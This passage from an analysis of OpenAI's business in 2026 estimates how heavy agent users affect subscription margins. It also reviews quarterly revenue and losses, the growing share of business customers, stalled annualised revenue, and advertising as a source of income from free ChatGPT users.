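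The loss depends heavily on the assumptions. If caching cut the cost of serving her by 70%, to about $19, OpenAI would just about break even. On Pro 100, OpenAI would make a profit on her even without caching, provided the higher price didn't encourage her to delegate more.

What matters for OpenAI is the mix of subscribers. If a share *h* of them behave like her and the rest like him, the average monthly margin in dollars is

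20 − 63.8*h* − 3(1 − *h*) = 17 − 60.8*h*,

which reaches zero when *h* is 28%. Under these assumptions, a plan that makes good money from chat would lose money if more than about a quarter of its subscribers became keen users of agents. OpenAI can prevent that by setting the allowance low enough, but then people hit the limit just as they start to rely on the agent.

### Revenue, losses and the shift to businesses

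OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The loss figures come from investor documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The second-quarter revenue below is calculated from the loss and the margin.

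| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss leaves out pay in company stock, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion.

The loss per dollar of revenue fell even though costs rose more than revenue. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue. Those costs presumably include research and training for future models as well as running agents and chats, so OpenAI isn't necessarily losing money on the tasks it sells.

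Business revenue reached the forecast 50% share early. On November 4, Greg Brockman said that businesses supplied more than half of revenue, and the company said its annualised business revenue had doubled during the third quarter. The two statements are consistent. If businesses supplied 40% of second-quarter revenue, that was about $2.7 billion. Doubling it gives $5.4 billion, or 54% of $10 billion, and revenue from everyone else would have grown by about 14%. A fall in consumer revenue therefore probably doesn't explain why the business share passed 50%.

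It is harder to say how much of this came from agents. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, connects the faster growth to the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits newer models and business products in general. 金融界 adds that demand for the image model helped raise API revenue. OpenAI had also cut prices aggressively. 新浪网 reported that the number of businesses using OpenAI's products rose from about 2 million in June to 2.5 million in late September. That increase is far too small to double revenue, so existing customers must have been spending more or new ones must have been unusually large. Longer agent tasks could plausibly explain both.

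But OpenAI also sells agents to consumers. It had more than 9 million paying business users in February. If 17.3% of them used Codex, the rate among organisational users in June, they would make up about 1.6 million of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users. At that rate, companies would have needed over 14 million accounts to supply half of Codex's users. So most people using Codex in June probably had personal plans, and their payments counted as consumer revenue.

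Annualised revenue then stalled at about $50 billion from October to the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's target, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. That is 25% above the third-quarter rate, so the final quarter should still set a record, but two months without growth is a bad sign for a company that needs more revenue to cover its costs. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the October figure was also $20 billion lower than the one OpenAI had given investors a month before. A company doesn't normally lose more than a quarter of its sales in a month, so the gap probably reflects how OpenAI calculated the earlier number.

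OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. In November it raised the first $11 billion of a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, but by December it was struggling to complete the round. It had put off its stock market listing until 2027. In a memo on December 3, Brockman told staff to plan six months ahead rather than two years and to judge projects by "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, though the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

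### Advertising as a way to earn from chat

In his memo, Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that needs "a second step to turn into revenue". For most of the past year, that step was getting people to subscribe. Advertising is another, and it brings in revenue even if the user never delegates anything.

Sam Altman had once called ads in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a "last resort". OpenAI began showing them in February 2026, and Anthropic mocked the reversal in its Super Bowl commercials. Annualised advertising revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion in August, but that was still only about 2.5% of OpenAI's annualised third-quarter revenue.

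An annual $1 billion comes to about 91 cents for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who don't pay. A Go subscriber brings in $96 a year, as much as about a hundred free users. At the hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, 91 cents covers about 180 answers a year, or one every other day. Ads would have to earn several times as much per person to cover the cost of someone who chats daily, and OpenAI doesn't show ads to everyone.

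Even so, advertising suits the chatbot better than it suits agents. Someone who asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy is looking at the screen and may click on an ad beside the answer. When a dot compares internet plans overnight, nobody is there to see an ad, and its owner could reasonably object if advertisers influenced which plan it picked. Unlimited free chat also gives OpenAI more places to put ads. If the ad business keeps growing, OpenAI will have a financial reason to keep people asking ChatGPT questions, whatever happens to the agents.
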